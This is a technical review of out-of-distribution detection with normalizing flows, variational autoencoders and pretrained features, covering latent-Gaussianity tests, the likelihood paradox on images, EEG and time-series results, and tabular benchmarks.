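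Sorting discards the order of the coordinates, so A² can't detect patterns in their arrangement. The second statistic detects such patterns by breaking the latent vector into waves of different frequencies, measuring the power at each frequency, and dividing the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. The expected result is 1 for independent Gaussian coordinates. Rearranging the coordinates of a Gaussian draw in ascending order leaves A² unchanged but raises the power-spectrum statistic to more than 18, because most of the power moves to the lowest frequencies. Rescaling a latent vector to the typical length doesn't affect this statistic, since it changes the mean and standard deviation of the powers by the same factor.

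To combine the two statistics, the detector converts each into its percentile among held-out inliers and takes the higher percentile. This maximum needs its own threshold because, if the two statistics were independent, flagging every input with a maximum above the 95th percentile would flag 9.75% of inliers rather than 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out data, using one half for the percentiles and the other for the final threshold.

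They prove that this controls the false-alarm rate, but their bound is loose. With 5,000 held-out images and a 5% target, the bound guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%, with 95% confidence. The ranking argument for held-out inliers gives a stronger guarantee on average. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were close to the targets.

### Results on images

Bomatter and colleagues compared Signal in the Noise with three density-based scores, using the same trained flow for all four. The table gives AUROCs.

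| Trained on | Tested against | Data density | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

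Signal in the Noise came first on every pair except SVHN against CelebA, where all four scores were nearly perfect. Its weakest score was 0.671, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, which means that it rates a random face as more normal than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about a third of the time.

Results on that pair also depend heavily on how the images are resized. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to match the CelebA faces makes them blurry, and a detector can pick up the blur without recognising anything else. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces instead. They cite another team's detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when that team switched from enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to shrinking the faces.

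Signal in the Noise also tested 19 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 images. Its method averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for data density. It was much better than the others at detecting JPEG compression, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.65 for DoSE. It did worst on changes in contrast, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.70 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Of its two statistics, the Anderson–Darling statistic was better at detecting changes in brightness, and the power spectrum was better at detecting motion blur.

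The detector also flags some normal images. When an image has a large area of constant background, that area remains visible in its latent vector, and the Anderson–Darling statistic is very high. This happens with normal CIFAR-10 images as well as with outliers. Bomatter and colleagues think the likely cause is the U-Net, the neural network they used. The flow has not fully mapped these inliers to its Gaussian target, so the test correctly rejects Gaussianity and the detector wrongly flags the images as anomalies.

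### "Gaussian if and only if in-distribution"

Signal in the Noise starts from the claim that latent vectors follow the standard Gaussian if and only if the inputs follow the training distribution. This is true for a perfect invertible flow, but the claim is about distributions, so it doesn't imply that each outlier's latent vector will look different from a Gaussian sample.

Suppose the outliers' latent vectors are ordinary Gaussian draws, except that the first ten coordinates are always positive. Only one in 1,024 normal inputs has this property, so someone who knew which coordinates to check could easily identify the outliers. But the pattern raises the expected share of positive coordinates by only 0.16 percentage points, while random variation in that share has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The Anderson–Darling statistic and the power spectrum would barely change.

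Whether an input is flagged also depends on which perfect map training finds. A reflection of the latent space is enough to change the result, whereas changing a density score's result requires a complicated map like Le Lan and Dinh's twist. Suppose an inlier's latent vector looks like a typical Gaussian sample, and an outlier's latent vector has the same length but all its coordinates are equal. Reflecting the latent space in the plane midway between the two vectors swaps them. This reflection preserves the standard Gaussian, all lengths and all volumes, so the new flow is also perfect and gives every input the same data density as before. But Signal in the Noise now accepts the outlier and flags the inlier.

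A random rotation would weaken the test more generally. It sends any fixed latent vector of length √3,072 to a random point on the sphere of that radius, and that point's coordinates look almost exactly like independent Gaussian draws. The test could then detect little besides unusual lengths, which the latent norm test already measures.

The high AUROCs on images must therefore come partly from how the trained network arranges its latent coordinates. The background patches suggest that the network preserves much of an image's layout, so patterns in unusual images carry over to their latent vectors. This helps detection, but the Gaussian target doesn't guarantee it.

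Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't limit the share of missed outliers without making assumptions about them. They analyse one case, in which the outliers' latent coordinates are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation other than 1. The Anderson–Darling test works well on these outliers, but so would the latent norm test, because the latent vectors' lengths scale with the standard deviation. The power-spectrum statistic doesn't help here because it ignores scale.

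### Brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the same four scores on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They trained flows on two hospital datasets, TUAB (more than 2,300 participants) and CAUEEG (1,122 participants). Each input was a two-second recording from 19 channels, or 3,800 numbers.

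The outliers were normal test recordings altered in ways that can happen in a clinic, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order or using the wrong sampling rate. There were five types of change, each at three settings, for a total of 15 conditions. The table shows AUROCs for some of these conditions, with TUAB first and CAUEEG second.

| Change | Data density | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
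|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.14 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Activity below 2 Hz reduced | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Activity above 15 Hz reduced | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

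On TUAB, Signal in the Noise had the highest AUROC in all 15 conditions. On CAUEEG, DoSE beat it in six. The data density failed in the same way as on images, because removing fast activity makes a recording smoother and raises its density. Completely flat recordings had the highest densities.

Several of these changes directly alter the frequencies in a recording, which may suit a detector based on the power spectrum. The results are also less clear without artificial changes. Signal in the Noise reports an AUROC of 0.74 for a flow trained on CAUEEG and tested against TUAB, but below 0.55 with the datasets swapped. Bomatter and Gouk don't treat this as a failure, since it isn't clear that patients from one hospital are outliers for the other.

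They also measured whether detection helps a diagnostic model. A classifier that labels TUAB recordings as normal or abnormal was 80.5% accurate on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% when they added an equal number with a doubled sampling rate. They then set Signal in the Noise for a 1% false-alarm rate and let the classifier skip any recording the detector flagged. The classifier labeled about half of the mixed set, with 80.7% accuracy. The detector rejected 1.5% of unaltered recordings, slightly above the 1% target.

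Among unaltered recordings, however, the anomaly score was a poor predictor of the classifier's errors, and the classifier's own confidence predicted them better. Skipping recordings that either measure rejected raised accuracy on the mixed set to 84.1%, and the classifier answered 43.7% of cases.

### Time series

Checking latent vectors against the target distribution doesn't always detect anomalies better than using the data density. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) trains a flow that maps each observation to a latent vector, given recent observations. The target is a Gaussian whose mean moves over time according to a simple linear rule. Once this mean is subtracted, the latent vectors of normal data should look like independent standard Gaussian draws. The detector applies a multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov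 test to the latent vectors in a moving window, so it judges short stretches of a series instead of single observations.

In an artificial series with altered frequencies and amplitudes, the test detected changes in amplitude that the data density missed. With windows of 64 observations, the test scored 0.960 on VUS-PR, compared with 0.928 for the data density. VUS-PR summarises precision and detection rate over many thresholds and allows some leeway at the edges of an anomaly. The test scored below the data density with windows of 20, which gave noisier results, and with windows of 400, which diluted the anomalies. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend a window of roughly the cube of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for their four-dimensional series but about 29 billion for a small colour image.

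On the 1,080 series of the public benchmark TSB-AD, the data density did better than the test on latent vectors, scoring 0.41 against 0.34 on series with one variable and 0.35 against 0.29 on series with several. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that many of the real anomalies are isolated spikes, which a window of normal observations can hide.

They also ran their test on the training data to check whether each flow had reached its target. In one group of heart recordings, none of the trained flows passed. In a group of stock-market series, all of them passed, but the data density still scored higher, 0.94 to 0.82.

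## What trained flows do on images, tables and pretrained features

Data density works well as an anomaly score on most tables of measurements, but on photographs it can rank outliers as more normal than nearly all inliers. The flows all have Gaussian targets, so the difference must come from the data and the learned map.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

A year before proposing the typicality test, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that flows give high density to images unlike their training data. They trained Glow on one dataset and measured the density it gave to others. They express density in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density.

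| Glow trained on | Measured on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 2.057 |

A gap of 1.075 bits per coordinate adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 coordinates, so the density of a typical house-number image is roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

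Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave SVHN a higher density than their own test images. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower density, so the failure is not symmetric. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the failure in two models that aren't flows, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, and the continuous flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained in 2026 showed it too. In Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, a blank grey image got the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 15.773 for random pixels.

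They then split the log-density into a latent-density term and a volume term. House numbers had slightly lower latent densities than CIFAR-10 images, as anomaly detection requires, but much higher volume terms. To test whether the volume term caused the problem, they trained a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers only shift coordinates. It still assigned higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

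### Narrow data inside wide data

Nalisnick and colleagues start their explanation of the constant-volume flow with the spread of the data. Suppose inliers follow a standard Gaussian on the line, the model has learned that distribution exactly, and outliers follow a Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the model, the average log-density of a dataset centred on zero is −0.919 minus half its variance, which is −1.42 for the inliers and −1.04 for the outliers. The outliers get the higher average because they stay closer to the peak.

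The effect grows quickly with the number of coordinates. In this example, the density score's AUROC falls from 0.30 with one coordinate to 0.02 with ten independent coordinates of the same kind.

For images, the team approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean image, which they took to be the same for both datasets. The average log-density of outliers minus that of inliers is then about

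½ Tr[ H (Σ_out − Σ_in) ]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, Σ_out and Σ_in are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For the constant-volume Glow with a standard Gaussian target, this becomes

½ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over pixels. The α values depend on the flow's weights, but they are squared and so can't be negative. The formula therefore predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the weights are. The same would hold if the Gaussian target were replaced with any other whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, such as a logistic distribution.

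Several observations fit this account. A flow trained on ImageNet, which has the most varied pixels of the datasets they compared, gave higher densities to the CIFAR datasets and SVHN than to ImageNet. Reducing the contrast of images raised their density. Averaging five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap, and the gap was present throughout the ordinary Glow's training.

But the team calls the approximation crude, and it is least reliable for images far from the mean. The final formula also ignores correlations between pixels. Images of uniformly random pixels have a total variance only about a third higher than CIFAR-10's, yet the ordinary Glow needs more than four times as many bits to encode them as it needs for CIFAR-10 photographs. Variance explains which of two photographic datasets gets the higher density, but the density a flow assigns clearly also depends on how neighbouring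 pixels relate.

### What coupling layers learn

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to see where the high densities come from. A coupling layer replaces each coordinate x that it changes with

(x + t) × exp(s)

Here t and s are the shift and log-scale that the layer's network computes from the unchanged coordinates. The s values add up to the volume term, so training rewards large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever is left of x after the shift, and the Gaussian target penalises large latent coordinates. The layer can therefore use a large s without a large penalty only if −t predicts x accurately.

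If a single layer's output goes directly to the Gaussian, the best scale factor, exp(s), is one over the typical prediction error, so halving the error adds one bit to the log-density for each predicted coordinate. By this rough measure, we would expect a gap of one bit per dimension if pixels in images of house numbers were about twice as predictable as those in photographs of animals and vehicles.

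In most images, a pixel is easy to predict because it usually resembles its neighbours. Flows such as RealNVP commonly split the image in a chessboard pattern, so each predicted pixel has unchanged pixels beside it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on the clothing images in FashionMNIST, and their plots show that it predicted handwritten digits just as well. The scale factors were largest in flat areas, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. That would explain why a blank image has the highest density, and it fits Osada and colleagues' results on simple images.

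The latent vectors also keep the layout of the image, so the outline of a digit remains visible. The team also used a flow trained on faces and replaced the latent coordinates for a small square in the middle of each image with new random draws. When they ran the flow backwards, the surroundings were almost unchanged and the square contained part of a face, even when the original image was a house number.

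Removing the neighbouring pixels doesn't fully solve the problem. With a horizontal split, each layer has to predict one half of the image from the other. When a network trained on clothing was given digits, the first layer failed at this, as expected, but the second and third layers reproduced the missing halves almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

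They tried two changes to the architecture that make both shortcuts harder:

- A cyclic split, in which information about one part of the image has to pass through several layers before it can help to predict that part again.
- A bottleneck, which forces the network inside each coupling layer to squeeze its input into a few numbers before predicting.

With the cyclic split, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average density than digits, reversing the usual result, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Narrowing the bottleneck from 100 values to 10 had a similar effect. The density of digits fell while that of clothing stayed about the same, but house numbers still had a slightly higher density than faces.

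The comparison of splits is good evidence that the choice of map matters. The flows had the same size, input pixels and Gaussian target, and differed only in how their layers divided the image. The comparison doesn't show that coupling layers cause the failure in general, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders fail without them. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, asked the authors to state from the beginning that they study one type of flow. The authors hypothesise that much of their account carries over to other types.

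### Equal training scores, different outliers

Kirichenko and colleagues also argue that the training objective has little influence on which inputs count as anomalous. Given any bounded density p, a finite training set and a finite list of other inputs, they construct a second density that matches p on every training example and is arbitrarily high on the listed inputs.

The construction has three steps:

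1. Draw a ball around each training example, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the probability. Leave the density inside them unchanged.
2. Draw balls around the listed inputs with a total volume of 1/(2c), where c is the density one wants there.
3. Move all the remaining probability into this second set of balls.

At least half of the probability moves, so the new density around the listed inputs is at least ½ ÷ (1/(2c)) = c. The training likelihood doesn't change, so a developer who sees only the training score can't tell the two models apart, even if the listed inputs are house numbers.

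The construction here changes the data density, so unlimited data would rule it out. Le Lan and Dinh's swap would still be possible, because it rearranges latent vectors without changing the data density. With a finite dataset, the objective doesn't fully determine the density a flow learns, so the architecture and training method must determine the rest. Most held-out inliers would fall outside the balls and have density zero, so testing on them would reveal the flaw in the artificial density above. The same test would not detect a model that gives high density to all smooth images, which is closer to what flows learn.

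Flows have enough capacity to separate datasets by density. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow to raise the density of one dataset while lowering that of another, and it separated the two cleanly. But this didn't generalise to a third dataset, as a flow trained to give CIFAR-10 high density and images of faces low density still gave images of house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10.

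### Entropy can outweigh a real difference

An identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem states when a density score ranks two datasets the wrong way round on average. Let P be the distribution of inliers, Q that of outliers and M the model. Then

average log-density of inliers − average log-density of outliers = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy. To derive it, note that the average of −log M over draws from any distribution equals that distribution's entropy plus its KL divergence from M. For a perfect model KL(P‖M) is zero, and the average ranking reverses whenever H(P) − H(Q) is greater than KL(Q‖P). Outliers that are sufficiently simple get a higher density even though the model is right. (Some researchers blame estimation error instead.)

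The Glow results give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Treat each flow as a perfect model of its own dataset, so that its bits per dimension equal the entropy. SVHN then has an entropy of 2.057 bits per dimension, and describing it with the CIFAR-10 model costs 2.389, a penalty of 0.332. CIFAR-10 has an entropy of 3.464. The identity becomes

0.332 − 0 + 2.057 − 3.464 = −1.075

which is the gap in the table. The penalty for being unlike CIFAR-10 adds up to about 1,000 bits per image, so the two populations differ enormously. But the house numbers are simpler by 1.4 bits per dimension, and that is worth more than four times the penalty.

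Changing coordinates with an invertible map preserves the KL divergences but shifts each dataset's entropy by the average of the map's volume term over that dataset. The entropy account therefore explains the failure in pixel coordinates but does not imply that the failure must occur in other coordinates.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) try to repair the ranking by changing the entropies. Their first experiment uses knowledge that a real detector wouldn't have. They added faint random noise to the house numbers only, and measured the density under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces. A standard deviation of about 0.01, or two and a half brightness levels out of 256, was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and images have d coordinates, they prove that the average gap in favour of inliers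 is at least

(d/2) log( exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ² ) − H(P) − KL(P‖M)

which rises with σ.

A working detector can't add noise only to outliers, so the paper's method, SPEM, adds noise to every image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks. A ResNet-152 network pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features. SPEM finds the training image with the most similar features and adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), where λ is that similarity. The flow then scores the noisy image. The paper reports tests on ten pairs of datasets with ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers, and the table gives AUROCs for five of those pairs.

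| Trained on | Tested against | Data density | SPEM | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two columns show that almost all of the detection comes from the pretrained network. In "Noise alone", the flow's input is not the image but random noise whose strength depends on λ (with 0.1 in place of 0.4). This does as well as SPEM or better on these pairs. "Similarity alone" drops the flow and uses λ as the score, and it equals or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. The flow gives stronger noise a lower density, so its score repeats information already in λ.

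Kim and Yoon argue that SPEM can help when similarity is less informative, not that it beats λ. They tested this by drawing λ at random so that it separated inliers from outliers with an AUROC of only 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.82 with a flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10. But the flow's data density reaches 0.997 on the same pair when no noise is added to the images, so SPEM does worse here than density alone. The experiments support the claim that density on pixels mainly tracks entropy, but they are much weaker evidence for a new way to use flows.

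### Why tables rarely show the failure

Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two tables of particle physics measurements, with 15 and 50 features. They trained it on one class of event and treated the other as outliers. The inliers had a higher average density than the outliers every time, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

Two datasets are a small sample, and an AUROC of 0.71 could mean either that the flow failed or that the classes overlap. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a much larger test, comparing a flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tables in the ADBench benchmark. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. Their flow was NICE, an early design whose volume term is the same for every input, so its data density ranks inputs only by the length of their latent vectors.

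The flow did best overall, with an average AUROC of 0.858 compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It came first or second on 40% of the tables. It scored below 0.5 on only one table, a set of measurements on yeast proteins, where its AUROC was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 there. RealNVP, a more flexible flow, did worse than NICE on every overall measure, and so did the typicality test.

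Kim and colleagues count a flow as failing only if most other detectors beat it and even the narrowest of these wins exceeds a set margin, between 0.3 and 0.6 in their main analysis. This test is demanding, because one near-tie is enough for the flow to avoid being counted as a failure. On the yeast data, the narrowest win was 0.0002. Using the widest win instead would not change the conclusion, however, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any table. A more serious qualification is that they chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over the same tables, which requires labelled anomalies. All the methods were tuned this way, but a developer without labels could not do the same.

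Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why tables are easier. The first is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features. They prove that when the inliers' coordinates are independent and the outliers are simple enough to reverse the ranking, a lower bound on the gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of coordinates. To test this, they reduced photographs to a smaller number of approximately independent components and trained a RealNVP on those. The table gives the AUROCs.

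| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 components | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Using fewer components moved every result, good or bad, towards 0.5, as expected if each coordinate adds a little evidence in the same direction, whether right or wrong. A low dimension can explain why a reversed ranking would be mild on a table, but not why the ranking is usually correct. Reducing the dimension also didn't help on ADBench's widest table, which describes internet advertisements with 1,555 features. The flow reached 0.875 on the original features and at most 0.858 after the team compressed them.

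Their second reason is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. They measure this by estimating how many directions the data really vary in and dividing by the number of coordinates. The ratio is at most 2% for four image datasets and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 50%, but that share means little without the figure for the other 19 tables. The team leaves out genomic tables, which can have tens of thousands of closely related columns and may behave more like images.

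A side experiment by Kim and colleagues bears on which map training finds. They trained flows on draws from one Gaussian and used a Gaussian with a different mean as the outliers. The two distributions have equal entropy, so a perfect model would rank them correctly on average. But with NICE, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of coordinates grew into the thousands, because inliers and outliers had latent vectors of the same length. Swapping the two distributions mostly gave an AUROC of 1. The problem also disappeared when they replaced the networks' activation function, which developers rarely choose with anomalies in mind. Kim and colleagues have not seen the effect in real data.

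### Density on pretrained features

If the problem is the pixels, one remedy is to fit the density to features from a network trained to recognise objects. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,792 features. They trained a RealNVP on the features of one dataset and tested it on the features of two others. When trained on faces or on house numbers (SVHN), it had AUROCs above 0.999. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, it had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.06 for a RealNVP trained on pixels.

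Cook, Lavoie and Waslander fitted flows to features again in 2024. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that several such studies, including the 2024 one, did not compare their results with the leading methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. They made the comparison using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. Such a model can be run as a deterministic equation that maps feature vectors to a Gaussian, which gives a density in the same way as a continuous flow. Their features came from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the inliers. The AUROCs below are averages over the outlier datasets that OpenOOD classes as close to the training data.

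| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data density | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Density at the Gaussian end | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
| One Gaussian fitted to the features | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 |

On CIFAR-10, both densities from the diffusion model come close to the best methods. On ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet categories, the data density is barely better than guessing, and a single Gaussian with independent coordinates easily beats it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 categories. The Gaussian describes the features far more crudely, so its better result also shows that a more flexible density model isn't necessarily a better detector.

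They justify density scores by proving that no other score has a higher AUROC if outliers are spread evenly over the feature space. Whether outliers are spread evenly depends on the coordinates, so the guarantee depends on the choice of features. They suggest that there may always be a transformation that makes the outliers evenly spread, but finding it would require knowing how the outliers are distributed.

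The latest results suggest that better features reduce the need for an elaborate density model. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features from DINOv3, a family of image networks, and from Qwen3, a family of language models, without retraining either. Their simplest detector estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the inliers' features x and scores a new input by

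(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This quantity, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is the squared length of the latent vector under the linear map z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The detector is therefore a simple flow with a Gaussian target and a constant volume term. The table shows its AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3.

| Inliers | Outliers | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
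| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of photographs chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, flows trained on pixels stay close to 0.5, while this linear map reaches 0.97. A second detector uses a small diffusion model to measure typicality locally. On the two ImageNet-200 pairs, it trailed by an average of 0.093 with the small network, but the difference was only 0.005 with the large one.

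Larger models don't always give better results. Against SVHN, results declined slightly with model size. In the language tests, the linear detector improved on CLINC150, a set of user requests, from 0.791 with BERT, an older model, to 0.903 with the largest Qwen3. On a second benchmark, which compares film reviews with other kinds of text, BERT scored 0.965, higher than any Qwen3 model.

Barkley and colleagues also observe that as networks get larger and stronger, the inliers' scores spread out more, but the outliers move away faster. The features don't simply become more Gaussian, so good detection doesn't require a close match to the target distribution.

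### How much the features explain

These studies all use a Gaussian target, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN ranges from 0.03 to above 0.99, so the target doesn't determine how well a detector works. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the features, because other things changed along with them.

When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced pixels with EfficientNet features, they also replaced the flow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones. The type of flow can matter a lot even on pixels. RealNVP's data density had an AUROC of 0.11 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, while Kim and Yoon got 0.88 with ResFlow, although they also enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times. Barkley and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they kept the scoring rule and changed only the network, but larger networks also produce longer feature vectors.

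Pretraining also brings in outside knowledge, so a detector that uses pretrained features hasn't learned what is normal from the inliers alone. EfficientNet and ResNet-152 were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which show many of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. More recent networks were trained on much larger collections, which probably include pictures resembling both the inliers and the outliers. This helps in practice, but it may not help with images unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as scans from a new instrument.

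Unlike a flow, these pretrained networks are not invertible, so they can also discard the information that would reveal an anomaly. If a network gives a product with a hairline scratch the same features as an intact one, no density on those features can separate them. The pixels still contain that information, even if a density model trained on them uses it badly.

### Inspecting several products at once

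ADBench includes features from MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured items with and without defects. Kim and colleagues' flow reached an AUROC of 0.91 on these features, higher than the six deep detectors in the comparison. It still ranked the defective item as more normal in 9% of pairs of one defective and one intact item.

A factory may want one detector for many products. A flow with a single Gaussian target then has to map all of them to that Gaussian, and a defective item could land between two products, close to the centre. An obvious response is to use a mixture target with a separate Gaussian for each product, but this does not guarantee that defects will fall outside the distribution of normal items.

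The mixture does solve one problem. With the two clusters centred at −5 and 5, a single Gaussian target sends the empty gap at 0 to the point of highest latent density. If the target is a mixture of the same two clusters, the only increasing map that reaches it exactly leaves every point where it is, so the gap keeps its low density and a score based on the latent vector alone can detect points there.

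The claim fails with two or more coordinates. A mixture of Gaussians has positive density everywhere, so it meets the conditions of Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition. For any chosen defect, some perfect map therefore puts it at the centre of a product's cluster and puts an intact item in the gap between clusters. Product labels don't prevent this, because they contain no information about defects. If the score includes the volume term, the choice of target doesn't affect a perfect flow's score. The mixture can then help only by making the density easier to learn, and experiments have to demonstrate that benefit for the products and defects in question.

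## Encoders that cannot be inverted: variational autoencoders and Gaussian-target self-supervised models

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and several recent self-supervised models also map their training data to an approximately Gaussian distribution. Their encoders usually output far fewer numbers than they receive, so they can discard the information that would reveal an anomaly, as the pretrained networks can.

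### The two terms of a VAE's objective

For each input x, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate. Together these describe a Gaussian q(z|x), which is the input's code. The decoder turns a draw z from the code into a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). Training maximises

average of log p(x|z) over draws from the code − KL(q(z|x) ‖ target)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that differ from the target, and for a standard Gaussian target the penalty is

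½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

which is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The whole objective is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-density that the target and the decoder together give the input. It equals log p(x) when the encoder gives x the best possible code for that decoder.

The two terms conflict. If every code equalled the target, the codes would contain no information about the inputs and the decoder could not reconstruct anything. A useful VAE keeps the codes apart, so only their average over the training data could match the target. The loss doesn't require even that. Averaged over the training data, the penalty equals

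information the codes carry about the inputs + KL(average code ‖ target)

and training can accept a mismatch in the second part if it improves reconstruction.

Suppose the data come in two equally common kinds, and the encoder centres the codes for one kind at −0.96 and for the other at 0.96, both with standard deviation 0.28. Taken together, the codes have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the target. But their density at zero is 0.004, a hundredth of the target's 0.399, so training inputs almost never get codes near zero. An outlier that blends the two kinds might get a code centred at zero with the same standard deviation. Its penalty would be 0.81, compared with 1.27 for every normal input, so it would look more normal than the training data whether scored by the penalty or by the target's density.

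In practice, a VAE can reconstruct its inputs well without having Gaussian codes, as Jawahar, Aarrestad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Variational Autoencoders for New Physics Detection at the LHC*. Increasing the penalty's weight brings the codes closer to the Gaussian target but typically worsens reconstruction.

### An anomaly in a discarded direction

A VAE offers three kinds of anomaly score. The first is computed from the code, using either its KL penalty or the target density at its mean. The second is the reconstruction error, and the third is the full evidence lower bound, used as an approximate log-density.

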